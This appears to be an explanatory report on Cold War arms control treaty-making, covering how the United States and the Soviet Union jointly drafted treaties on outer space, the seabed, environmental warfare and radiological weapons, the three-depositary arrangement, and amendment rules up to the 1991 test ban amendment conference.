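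The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation in peaceful biology. It also proposes a further working group on verification, open to all parties. In August delegations agreed on most of the subjects the verification talks might cover, but they still disagreed about whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. The United States questioned the phrase "legally binding", while Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the report at recent sessions.

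The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Even if the group adopts its report, the parties will have agreed only to keep discussing verification, and inspections would require a further agreement.

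### Did the drafting method cause the weakness?

Joint drafting explains fairly well why the convention lost the investigation procedure. Britain had proposed it and several other committee members wanted something similar, but the co-chairmen left it out and did not put it back. In a more open negotiation, those states might have kept it, although the Soviet Union might then have refused to join.

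The drafting method explains much less about why the convention lacks inspections. Britain had left routine inspection out of its own draft before the superpowers took over. The superpowers had also made safeguards compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Ad Hoc Group, which was open to every party, later spent six years on inspection without producing a treaty.

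Compliance with the convention was hard to verify, partly because of the biology. A biological inspector, unlike a nuclear one, has no fixed quantity of material to check, because a laboratory can destroy a culture and later grow a new one from a tiny sample. The same equipment can also make either vaccines or weapons.

But inspection could sometimes work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq discovered that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. However, the Security Council had imposed the inspectors' powers on a defeated country, and few governments would accept such powers voluntarily.

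Many states wanted independent fact-finding in 1971, and many were ready in 2001 to accept visits to their own laboratories, so it seems wrong to say that most states did not want verification. The main obstacle in 1971 was the drafting powers. In 2001 it was the United States, which could block a text that it had not drafted.

The chemical weapons ban offers some support for drafting more openly. When American and Soviet diplomats resumed talks on chemical weapons in July 1977, the Americans suggested that the two sides agree only on key elements, to give other states a "concrete role" in writing the treaty and ensure that they accepted it, according to the State Department. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectorate, came out of a much wider negotiation and opened for signature in 1993. But that negotiation had also stalled over inspection for years, until Mikhail Gorbachev's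 government agreed in 1987 to admit inspectors to Soviet sites at short notice.

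## Did joint drafting work for outer space, the seabed, environmental warfare and radiological weapons?

Joint drafting produced treaties on outer space, the seabed and environmental warfare, but support for them declined. The General Assembly backed the outer space treaty unanimously, while 38 states voted against the environmental warfare treaty or abstained. The United States and the Soviet Union also proposed a ban on radiological weapons in 1979, but it never became a treaty. The two powers could agree fairly easily in all four cases because they were renouncing weapons they had little use for. The outcome depended more on what other states wanted and whether they could hold up the text.

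| Subject | Soviet opening position | American opening position | Common text | Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | Rules for all of outer space | Rules for the Moon and other celestial bodies only | December 1966 | Unanimous |
| Seabed | No military use beyond 12 miles | No weapons of mass destruction beyond 3 miles | October 1969 | 104 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| Environmental warfare | No military use of such techniques | Too early for a treaty | August 1975 | 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions |
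| Radiological weapons | A ban on all new weapons of mass destruction | A ban on radiological weapons alone | July 1979 | No treaty to vote on |

### Outer space

President Johnson proposed a treaty on exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies on 7 May 1966, and the Soviet government put forward similar principles on 30 May. Both countries hoped to land people on the Moon soon. Each submitted a complete draft on 16 June. They agreed to begin talks on 12 July, as the Americans wanted, and in Geneva, as the Soviets wanted. The forum was the 28-member legal subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space.

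In *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967), NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons compared the American and Soviet drafts article by article. The main difference was that the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, while the American one did not. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico also preferred the broader coverage, and the Americans gave way. In return, the Soviet delegate agreed to consider American provisions on reporting discoveries and visiting other countries' bases.

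Much of the rest went quickly because the Soviet draft largely repeated a declaration that the General Assembly had adopted in December 1963. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025), a study based on diplomatic archives, reports that the two powers had written that declaration in secret and agreed to oppose amendments to it. They had therefore settled many of the treaty's principles three years before the subcommittee discussed it.

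The United States and the Soviet Union still had to bargain over military equipment on the Moon, which the Soviets wanted to ban. The Americans replied that astronauts travelled on rockets that had come out of military research. In the final text, the Americans accepted a ban on military "installations" as well as bases and fortifications, and the Soviets agreed to allow any equipment needed for peaceful exploration.

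Visits to bases were harder to agree on. The American draft opened bases to visits "at all times", while the Soviets wanted access to be reciprocal and the two sides to agree on a time first. States with small space programmes or none feared that reciprocity would let only countries with bases inspect those of others. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, accepted the reciprocity requirement on the understanding that a country could turn away visitors only if their government had turned away its own. Japan, Italy and others wanted to protect the crews, so Article XII requires reasonable notice of a visit.

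The treaty nearly failed over tracking stations, which follow spacecraft from the ground. The United States had stations in many countries, and the Soviet Union, which wanted a comparable network, demanded that any party hosting one country's station offer the same facilities to others. Goldberg objected that this would burden countries with no space programme and reward those that refused to cooperate with anyone. Twelve states supported him. The subcommittee ended its session in September without a solution, and the Americans then settled the matter in private talks with the Soviets and with countries that hosted their stations. Article X requires a party to consider requests "on a basis of equality" but allows it to refuse them.

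Other states also won some changes. Developing countries had a phrase moved from the Soviet preamble into Article I, so that exploration had to benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. This was worth less than it seemed, because the US Senate's foreign relations committee recorded its understanding that the paragraph left the United States free to decide how to share the benefits of its space activities. Britain and other countries that worked through joint space organisations obtained an article on how the treaty applied to them. Egypt had a request added that the UN Secretary-General pass on information about space activities. Japan wanted countries to notify the Secretary-General before any potentially harmful experiment, but the Soviet Union would not give him that role.

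Some states hardly took part. Van Eijk found that Chad missed all the committee's meetings in 1966 and that Sierra Leone missed half of the legal subcommittee's. Small delegations had little time to prepare for meetings that the United States and the Soviet Union arranged at a few weeks' notice. India's delegate, Krishna Rao, brought a complete draft treaty in July, but his Lebanese colleague persuaded him not to submit it, for fear of upsetting their talks.

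The White House leaked the final text to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 9 December. The Assembly's political committee received it on 15 December and approved it within two days. Van Eijk concludes that the committee could approve the treaty but not change it. This is a fair description of December, but other governments had more influence in the summer, when the Americans widened the treaty partly because friendly and non-aligned governments wanted them to.

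The two powers gave up little by banning nuclear weapons in orbit. Both had supported an Assembly resolution against such weapons in 1963. Cyrus Vance, the American deputy defence secretary, told the Senate in 1967 that orbital weapons would be "inaccurate, costly, and dangerous" and less effective than existing missiles, according to *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements*. The ban still allowed spy satellites, as well as missiles that passed through space on their way to a target.

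Besides a weapons ban, the treaty offered other countries a right to explore space and rules that barred anyone from claiming the Moon and made the launching state liable for damage. Sixty states had joined by October 1971, and the number has since nearly doubled.

### The seabed

In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on all military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from shore. The ban would have outlawed the listening devices that the United States used on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. In May the United States submitted a narrower draft that banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It consulted its allies first, but the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) shows that the United States asked them only whether the draft was a suitable basis for negotiation, not whether they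 would sign it.

On 19 August the Soviets privately offered a new draft that dropped full demilitarisation. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, urged a quick, positive reply. In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* (1969), he called the offer a substantial move towards the American position and said the Soviets had given up "a strong propaganda advantage". The Americans in turn accepted a 12-mile limit.

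Washington's NATO allies had little time to consider its counter-draft. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), sent late on 11 September, asked the American mission to NATO to circulate it the next day and get approval by 15 September if possible. On 7 October the two co-chairmen presented a joint draft to the Geneva committee. According to the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Soviet delegate explained that nearly all coastal states had territorial waters no wider than 12 miles.

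The exceptions mattered a good deal because some countries claimed 200 miles. Governments were also arguing about who controlled the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast and often contains oil. A treaty that let foreigners examine objects on the shelf might weaken a coastal state's claim to it. Smaller states doubted that they could detect violations at all, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists. The United Nations' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* reports that states wanted the draft to strengthen rights over the shelf, coastal states' part in verification, and international machinery to carry out verification.

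The co-chairmen revised their draft three times, on 30 October 1969, 23 April 1970 and 1 September 1970. They continued to show it to allies first. The Soviet co-chairman gave the Americans the second revision on 13 April, and NATO governments had until 22 April to agree to it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970). Most of the changes had come up in talks with allies the previous autumn.

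Coastal states got much of what they wanted. Several states had criticised the October draft for borrowing its 12-mile limit from an existing maritime zone that applied to the water and not to the floor beneath it. The final text defines a separate seabed zone. Under Article III, any party may observe what others are doing beyond that zone. If consultations do not remove a suspicion, the parties are to cooperate on further checks, which may include inspection, and coastal states in the region may take part. A country without the equipment can ask another party for help or use UN procedures. Under Article IV, the treaty does not affect anyone's position on the law of the sea.

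The two powers did not create an international inspectorate or settle who controlled the continental shelf, so each government could join without giving up its position. The declarations in the UK government's list of parties show how those positions differed. Brazil declared that "observation" meant only what a ship might see in the normal course of navigation. Canada claimed the right to remove any weapon from its shelf, and India and Mexico claimed the right to destroy one. West Germany replied in 1976 that the Canadian and Indian declarations could not give those countries more rights than international law already did.

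The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December 1970. Peru, which claimed 200 miles of sea, voted against it and has never joined. By October 1971, 83 states had signed, but some that had doubts about the continental shelf were slow to ratify. Argentina ratified in 1983 and Brazil in 1988. Membership has reached only about 95, although the treaty requires little of most countries.

The Seabed Treaty also required little change from the states that drafted it. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* notes that the seabed was already free of nuclear weapons, and submarines carrying nuclear missiles were exempt. Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea*, written when the joint draft appeared, ranked the treaty well below the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in importance. The Americans also kept their listening devices.

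### Environmental warfare

From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make rain fall on North Vietnamese supply routes. In 1973 the US Senate called for a treaty against environmental warfare, and in July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to discuss the subject. The Soviet Union took its own proposal to the United Nations a month later. It wanted to ban any military use of techniques for modifying the environment, while the Americans still thought it too early to say whether a treaty would work.

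In December 1974 the General Assembly referred the question of environmental warfare to the Geneva committee. Tuzmukhamedov records that the committee held informal meetings from 4 to 8 August 1975 and that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 21 August. The drafts banned only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". This threshold reflected American caution and became the main point of dispute.

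Mexico and Argentina were among the states that wanted to remove the threshold. They argued that banning only large effects would imply that smaller ones were acceptable, much as the Soviet Union had once argued that a partial test ban would legalise underground tests. A threshold would also let an accused government admit changing the weather but deny that the damage was severe.

According to the United Nations record, the committee set up a working group in 1976 to consider any changes delegations proposed. The group kept the threshold but defined its terms. "Widespread" means covering several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means lasting for months or about a season, and "severe" means causing serious or significant harm to people, resources or property. Because the article uses "or", meeting one of these conditions is enough. Years of cloud seeding over a large area would probably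 meet at least one, while a single rainstorm over a stretch of road might meet none.

These definitions belong to a set of understandings on four articles. According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, the understandings are part of the negotiating record, not the convention's text. One of them lists effects such as earthquakes, tidal waves and changes in ocean currents. In a statement held by the Ford Library, American officials argued that the convention absolutely prohibited using any of these against another party. The critics, however, were concerned about operations smaller than these catastrophes.

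Other states had more success on complaints. The two powers accepted a Consultative Committee of Experts, which any party can ask to establish the facts before a case goes to the Security Council. It can't vote on matters of substance, but this was still more than the same negotiating committee in Geneva had obtained in the Biological Weapons Convention five years earlier.

The General Assembly approved the convention on 10 December 1976. Eight states, including Mexico, voted against it. It opened for signature in May 1977, with the UN Secretary-General as depositary instead of three governments. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* lists 48 signatories and 78 parties. Mexico and France have never joined, and later efforts to remove the threshold have failed.

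The divided vote doesn't fully explain the low membership. The Assembly had also divided over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state later joined, but only after its supporters had spent decades persuading governments. Nobody made a comparable effort for the environmental warfare convention. Few governments had the means to wage such warfare or much reason to fear it, and joining the convention brought no trade or technology.

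The two powers again gave up little. The United States had already stopped making rain over Southeast Asia, and neither country had a practical way to cause an earthquake or redirect an ocean current.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A UN commission counted such weapons among weapons of mass destruction in 1948. In 1969, the General Assembly asked the Geneva committee to look into radiological warfare (Zaleski, 2023, *New Types and Systems of WMD*). The Netherlands reported to the committee the next year that such warfare seemed to have little practical military value.

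In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed banning all new weapons of mass destruction, including types nobody had yet invented. The United States and its allies thought a treaty could not usefully ban unknown weapons, and preferred to deal with each type as it appeared. In 1976 the Americans suggested starting with radiological weapons. The two governments then negotiated in private for about two years.

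In July 1979 they presented an "agreed joint" proposal on the main elements of a treaty, which the Committee on Disarmament took up at its fortieth meeting. That autumn they also submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly, *Conclusion of an international convention prohibiting the development, production, stockpiling and use* (United Nations, 1979).

At the start of 1979, the Committee on Disarmament replaced the Geneva forum that the United States and the Soviet Union had co-chaired. The new committee had no permanent co-chairmen and decided by consensus. According to its records, its neutral and non-aligned members, known as the Group of 21, asked for a working group on radiological weapons. The committee set one up in 1980.

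Sweden then demanded that the treaty ban attacks on civilian nuclear plants, which the two powers had not expected. It argued that a country wanting to spread radiation would do better to bomb a nuclear power station or a store of used fuel than to build a special weapon. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi research reactor near Baghdad, and many governments came to see the proposal as urgent.

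The United States and the Soviet Union did not want the treaty on radiological weapons to cover attacks on nuclear plants. They said such attacks were a matter for the laws of war, and that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already protected nuclear power stations. But the protocol allowed exceptions and did not cover research reactors like the one in Iraq. The committee tried discussing the two subjects separately, but Sweden and its supporters blocked a treaty on the weapons alone.

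Non-aligned states also disliked the proposed definition of radiological weapons, which left out nuclear explosives, the most dangerous source of radiation in war. They feared that the omission would seem to legitimize nuclear weapons, and some wanted the treaty to include a commitment to nuclear disarmament. Others saw little point in banning a weapon that no army had. The talks continued into the early 1990s without producing a treaty.

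### Why three texts succeeded and one failed

The two powers gave up little, which helps explain why they could agree. But that can't explain why only three of their texts became treaties, because they gave up just as little in the radiological weapons text, which never became one.

Losing control of the committee hurt the two powers, because from 1979 any member could block a text. They could still have taken a finished treaty straight to the Assembly, as they did in 1968, when the committee would not endorse the Non-Proliferation Treaty and they sent it to New York as their own draft. The Assembly needed only a majority, so in 1976 they could accept 38 votes against or abstentions. They didn't try very hard this time, partly because relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and partly because neither cared much about a treaty banning a weapon it did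 not want.

Sweden's demand was also unusually restrictive, because a ban on attacking nuclear plants would have limited the targets the two powers' air forces and missiles could hit in a war. The powers had readily accepted changes that did not affect their military plans, such as the assurances coastal states wanted about the shelf, but they resisted this one.

Membership of the three treaties follows a different pattern, which has more to do with what each offered countries without the weapons. The Outer Space Treaty gave them legal rights and has the most parties. The seabed treaty mainly promised not to damage rights they already claimed. The environmental warfare convention, which has the fewest parties, offered protection against a threat few of them took seriously.

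## Why did these treaties have three depositaries?

Five of the six treaties named the American, British and Soviet governments as joint depositaries, so that a government could join through whichever of them recognised it. The sixth, the environmental warfare convention of 1977, named the UN Secretary-General as its depositary.

Recognising a government means formally accepting that it speaks for a state. In 1963 Germany, China, Korea and Vietnam each had two rival governments, and the three drafting powers disagreed about most of them. The Soviet Union recognised East Germany, but the United States and Britain did not. The United States recognised Chiang Kai-shek's Republic of China, which had held only Taiwan and some smaller islands since 1949. The Soviet Union and Britain recognised the People's Republic in Beijing.

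If the United States alone had received states' ratifications, it would have had to treat East Germany as a state or reject its ratification. The Soviet Union would have faced the same choice over Taiwan if it had been the only depositary.

American diplomats first tried to solve the problem with vaguer wording. Schwelb records that in July 1960, during the earlier test ban talks in Geneva, they proposed that a commission could admit any other "state or authority" that met certain requirements. The Soviet delegation called this "reactionary" and wanted the treaty open to all other states. The Americans and British dropped "authority" in April 1961 but still opposed letting any state join automatically. By 1963 they had accepted a treaty open to all states, so each power had to decide what to do when a government it did not recognise tried to join.

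### How the arrangement worked

Article III of the test ban treaty says that states shall deposit their ratifications with the three governments. Read literally, this could mean all three. The drafting powers agreed on a looser procedure, which they did not write into the treaty:

1. A government deposits its ratification in Washington, London or Moscow, or in more than one of them.
2. The capital that accepts it may notify the other two.
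3. Each of the others may accept the notification or refuse it.
4. If one refuses, the joining government still has obligations towards the capital that accepted its ratification. Whether it has any towards the capital that refused remains unclear.

States could also sign in any of the three capitals, each of which had its own copy of the treaty. The British copy, published as *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, includes the signatures other states added in London between 8 August and 9 October 1963.

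East Germany tested the procedure within days by signing in Moscow. The Soviet Union sent Britain a list of the states that had signed there, and on 16 August Britain rejected the entry for East Germany because it did not recognise the country as a sovereign state, according to The Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963). Eleven days later Britain added a general statement that no signature, deposit or notification by an unrecognised regime would bring about its recognition by any other state. The statement appears in the UK government list of parties, which includes neither East Germany nor Taiwan.

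### The dispute over Chiang Kai-shek

On 17 July 1963, early in the Moscow talks, Gromyko proposed the Soviet government as depositary because the talks were being held there. Harriman suggested a neutral country acceptable to all three powers. Three days later both men still regarded the article on joining as a matter of wording, according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. By 24 July the plan was for three depositaries, and Gromyko had made a statement about Chiang that alarmed Washington.

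The next day, when the treaty was ready for initialling, Harriman and Gromyko exchanged letters, then spent much of the afternoon trying to undo the exchange. Harriman reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that his letter set out a procedure for governments that one side did not recognise. Gromyko's reply rejected Chiang's right to join. Harriman asked him privately to withdraw it, because Chiang had strong support in the United States and the letter would make it impossible to win over the Senate.

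Gromyko explained that there were degrees of non-recognition. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with Franco's Spain or with Portugal, but it accepted that their governments existed. It did not accept even that much about Chiang's government. He saw Harriman's letter as an attempt to get Moscow to acknowledge indirectly that Chiang could lawfully join the treaty. Both men took back their letters.

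Harriman's remarks about Beijing changed during the meeting. He first warned that if he had to accept Gromyko's letter, he would reply that the United States would under no circumstances accept "Red China's accession". Later he said that Washington would not object if Beijing joined, although it did not recognise its government. The warning looks like a bargaining move, and the second statement was probably closer to American policy, since Harriman was already worried about a Chinese bomb.

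Lord Hailsham raised the legal difficulty that a government whose ratification counted would become a party and could vote on amendments. He suggested that an unrecognised government might instead declare itself bound without becoming a party. Gromyko thought this differed little from the American proposal. The three men never settled who would count as a party if the capitals' lists did not match.

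Gromyko then offered an oral understanding. If Chiang sent a ratification to Moscow, the Soviet Union would refuse it. If Washington accepted one, Moscow would consider this unlawful but would make no statement at the time. The same would apply in reverse to East Germany. Harriman wanted the reservation to cover unrecognised governments in general. Gromyko let him say "x" instead of naming Chiang, but added that the Soviets knew who "x" was.

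Hailsham was angry that the Americans had sent their letter without consulting him. He still helped word the understanding that Carl Kaysen, a White House official on the American team, read over the telephone to Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Harriman writes in *Harriman’s Personal Notes on Meeting with Gromyko, July 25* that the call began at 7 p.m. from the palace where the delegations were meeting. A New York operator first said that there was no such person as Bundy. Once Kaysen got through, Bundy left the line to consult Kennedy, who was on the telephone to the British prime minister.

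The State Department's *Telephone Conversation between Bundy and Kaysen, July 25* contains the clearest surviving version, in the wording Bundy repeated back. An unrecognised regime could deposit with any one depositary, but "nobody is bound to accept the notification". After a refusal, no one would comment further. Washington agreed at once, and the delegations had the formal texts in front of them at 7.15, according to Kohler in *Telegram 347 from Moscow, July 26*.

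The Wilson Center's summary of Antonín Gregor's *Explanatory Memorandum* (1963), a Czechoslovak foreign ministry report of 2 August, gives another account of Soviet motives. It says that Moscow wanted to be a depositary to prevent ratification by governments it did not recognise, notably West Germany and Taiwan. This fits Gromyko's first proposal, since a sole depositary in Moscow could have rejected Taiwan's ratification. It doesn't fit the final arrangement, under which Moscow could refuse Taiwan's papers but could not stop Washington from accepting them. The claim about West Germany is also doubtful, because the Soviet Union had had diplomatic relations with West Germany since 1955, and West Germany signed the treaty in Moscow.

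### Where states signed

Schwelb sorts the 105 signatories other than the original three by capital.

| Where they signed | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All three capitals | 80 | Most states, including West Germany |
| Washington and London | 6 | Cameroon, Niger, Portugal, South Korea, Spain, Uganda |
| Washington and Moscow | 2 | Somalia, Yemen |
| London and Moscow | 1 | Mongolia |
| Washington only | 13 | Taiwan (as China), South Vietnam, Guatemala, Haiti, Panama and eight African states |
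| Moscow only | 3 | East Germany, Byelorussia, Ukraine |

Washington had 101 of these signatures, London 87 and Moscow 86. The British list gives London 88 because it includes Cyprus. If Moscow had been the only depositary, 19 signatories would have had to sign in a capital they had avoided, compared with four if Washington had been the only one.

Some of the smaller groups resulted from particular disputes. Britain still recognised Yemen's royalists, so the republican government that had overthrown them signed in the other two capitals. Somalia had broken off relations with Britain that March. Mongolia had relations with Moscow and London but not with Washington. Byelorussia and Ukraine were Soviet republics with their own seats at the United Nations, although Western governments did not regard them as independent.

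Most of the eight African countries that signed only in Washington probably did so for convenience. All eight had become independent since 1960 and had few embassies. They did not always use Washington later. Gabon, for example, deposited a ratification in London in March 1964.

About three quarters of the signatories signed in all three capitals, although one would have been enough. Most states had no recognition dispute with any of the three depositary governments, and signing with all three avoided any appearance of taking sides.

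### Can a government be bound if it is not a state?

Secretary of State Rusk told the Senate that the United States need not accept notice of East Germany's signature, but that the East German regime would still have committed itself to obey the treaty. The United States had taken a similar position on the 1949 Geneva Conventions for the protection of war victims. It did not recognise East Germany but noted that the East Germans had accepted the conventions and intended to apply them.

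According to Schwelb, the international lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger objected in 1964 that depositaries "cannot have it both ways". In his view, a depositary could decide for itself whether East Germany was a state, but if it decided against, it could not also claim that the treaty imposed obligations on East Germany. That claim would treat East Germany as having rights and duties under international law, whatever the depositary called it. He made the same criticism of the Soviet attitude to Taiwan.

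Schwarzenberger seems right about the logic, and Bundy nearly conceded his point by saying that after a refusal the obligation was "not clearly made valid". But the contradiction did little harm. East Germany had no nuclear tests to stop, and if it had tested, Washington would have complained to Moscow, whose own obligations were not in doubt. The arrangement would have worked much less well for a government that could test and that Washington did not recognise. The People's Republic of China was such a government, but it refused to join.

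The silence that Gromyko promised in 1963 did not extend to later treaties. After South Vietnam ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Washington, the Soviet embassy declared in January 1972 that the Saigon authorities could not act for Vietnam. Romania called the ratification null and void that March. Both objections appear in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1972).

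### The Vienna and "all States" formulas

The drafting powers could instead have listed the kinds of state allowed to join. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 admits any UN member, but a state outside the UN can join only if all the parties entitled to attend the treaty's meetings agree to invite it.

The broader "Vienna formula" opened a treaty to members of the UN, its specialised agencies (such as the World Health Organization) or the IAEA, to parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, and to any other state the General Assembly invited. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) explains that drafters included the agencies because a permanent member of the Security Council could veto a state's admission to the UN, but no one could veto its membership of the agencies.

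In practice the formula favoured the West. West Germany, South Korea and South Vietnam had entered specialised agencies by 1963, while their communist rivals had not. Beijing was outside the UN system because Taiwan held China's seat, so a test ban using this formula would have excluded the government that the United States most wanted to restrain.

A clause opening a treaty to "all States" required somebody to decide what counted as a state. Secretary-General U Thant told the General Assembly that he would not decide such a political question himself, and could apply the clause only if the Assembly gave him a complete list of the disputed territories that qualified (statement cited in *The Depositary of International Treaties*, 1967).

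With three depositaries, nobody needed an agreed list of states. Each depositary government could apply its own view of who was a state, but as a result their records disagreed.

The Secretary-General could not simply have become a fourth depositary or replaced one of the three. According to the United Nations summary, he has never shared the role. His office reviewed the possibility of sharing it for a 1972 customs convention on shipping containers and found only one near-precedent, a convention on the legal privileges of UN agencies. States outside the UN could join that convention through the head of an agency, but only Nepal had done so. The office concluded that sharing the role would duplicate work and cause complications if the depositaries followed different practices.

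### Why the arrangement faded

The Biological Weapons Convention and a convention on damage caused by space objects, both opened for signature in the spring of 1972, still had three depositaries. The UN Secretary-General was the only depositary of a convention on registering space objects, opened in January 1975, and of the environmental warfare convention, opened two years later.

Two changes probably account for this. By late 1973 several of the worst recognition disputes had eased. Beijing had taken over China's UN seat in October 1971, and both German states had joined the UN in September 1973. Then, on 14 December 1973, the General Assembly agreed that the Secretary-General would apply an "all States" clause by following the Assembly's practice and asking for its opinion when in doubt. A month earlier, the Assembly had invited Guinea-Bissau and North Vietnam to a conference on the law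 of the sea and expressly called them states, which was the sort of indication he needed.

Making the Secretary-General the depositary gave each treaty a single list of parties, but it also meant that a majority of the General Assembly could settle a case that Washington or Moscow had previously decided for itself. The Secretary-General was also less willing to recruit parties than the three governments had been. In 1963 they had agreed to work together to bring other countries into the test ban. When a review conference of the environmental warfare convention asked the Secretary-General to encourage more states to join, he declined because a depositary was supposed to stay out of politics.

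### Taiwan after 1971

Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Washington in January 1970, as the Republic of China. In December 1971, after Taiwan had lost China's UN seat, the IAEA's board also recognised Beijing as China's only representative, so Taiwan could no longer make the usual safeguards agreement between a state and the agency.

The inspections continued anyway under agreements between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States, the latest of which dated from the same month as the board's decision. The agency now reports on "Taiwan, China" separately from its lists of states.

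On 1 January 1979 the United States switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing, after which none of the three depositaries recognised the government in Taipei. The United States kept Taiwan's ratification in its records, noting that the authorities on Taiwan said they would continue to abide by the treaty and that it regarded them as bound by it. Schwarzenberger had said a depositary could not do this, but the United States now did it openly. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed that spring, kept existing agreements with Taiwan in force under American law.

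When Beijing acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, it declared Taiwan's signature and ratification illegal and void. The usual count of 191 parties excludes Taiwan, which has no vote at the treaty's conferences. IAEA inspectors still visit its nuclear sites.

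## Who can amend the treaty once it is in force?

The test ban's three depositaries must also circulate any amendment that a party proposes, and call a conference on it if a third of the parties ask for one. Other states have made them call a conference only once. But no amendment can pass unless all three depositaries agree. This is a founding veto, a clause that requires the consent of named founding or privileged parties for any change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has a founding veto, and gives it to many more states.

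| Treaty | Support an amendment needs | States that can each block it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | A majority of all parties | The three original parties | Every party |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A majority of all parties | Every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, and every other party then on the IAEA's board | Parties that ratify it |
| Outer space, seabed, biological weapons and environmental warfare treaties | A majority of all parties | None | Parties that accept it |

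None of the six treaties lets a majority impose a new rule on a drafting power. Article II of the test ban, in NTI's *PTBT Treaty Text*, brings an amendment into force for all parties once a majority, including the original three, have ratified it. The founders and sixty other states could therefore bind a joining state that had voted against the change. That state could avoid the new rule only by withdrawing from the treaty on three months' notice.

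### Counting the votes and the vetoes

The test ban treaty has 125 parties, so 42 of them can force a conference and 63 can approve an amendment. The majority is counted from all parties, so abstaining or not attending the conference has the same effect as voting no. The United States, Russia and Britain can each block an amendment by not voting for it or by not ratifying it.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including North Korea. It takes 64 parties to force a conference on an amendment and 96 to approve one, whether or not North Korea is counted.

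The number of states with a veto depends on who sits on the IAEA's 35-member board on the day the depositaries circulate the amendment. The IAEA (2025) list of the 2025–26 board included all five nuclear-weapon states and two countries outside the treaty, India and Pakistan, so 33 states could each have blocked an amendment. Pakistan had won a two-year seat in the IAEA (2024) elections, and *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, does not name it among the eleven new members. If India still has its seat and every other member is a party to the treaty, 34 states now have a veto.

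In 2025–26 Luxembourg and Togo could veto amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they sat on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Indonesia and Sweden were not on the board and had no veto. Sweden gained one when it joined the board in September 2026.

Countries with large nuclear industries can usually veto an amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because any party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has a veto and these countries usually hold seats. Each year the outgoing board fills 13 of the seats, mostly with the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. The drafters presumably thought that an amendment that Japan or Canada ignored would be worth little.

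The board had only 25 members when the treaty opened in 1968, so the number of vetoes has risen without anyone amending the treaty. The number may rise again, because in 1999 the IAEA's members adopted an amendment to the agency's statute that would enlarge the board to 43. Two thirds of the members must accept the amendment, and it had still not taken effect in 2026, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of disputes over the board's seats.

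### The amendment conference of 1991

In the test ban's preamble, the three original parties said they sought to end all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and would keep negotiating toward that goal. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that the United States maintained this was not a legal commitment.

UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* describes the talks on a comprehensive test ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in Geneva in October 1977. The Soviet Union made concessions on inspection and on peaceful nuclear explosions. However, the US military and weapons laboratories resisted, and President Jimmy Carter shortened his proposed ban from five years to three and agreed to exempt very small explosions. The talks lapsed after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, and his administration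 formally withdrew in 1982.

Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators from many countries, had the idea of using Article II. By August 1988 it had persuaded Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia to propose an amendment that would add underground explosions to the ban. The network then spent months collecting requests for a conference. Peace Magazine reported at the time that requests from Tanzania and Papua New Guinea took the total past one third of the treaty's parties in March 1989.

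Britain and the United States strongly opposed the conference but had to help convene it. Article II sets no deadline, and the depositaries did not announce until November 1989 that the conference would take place in January 1991 (British government statement, Hansard 1989). The article also contains no rules of procedure. The parties held a separate meeting in mid-1990, where they dealt with the rules, the agenda and how to pay for the conference (UNODA list of documents).

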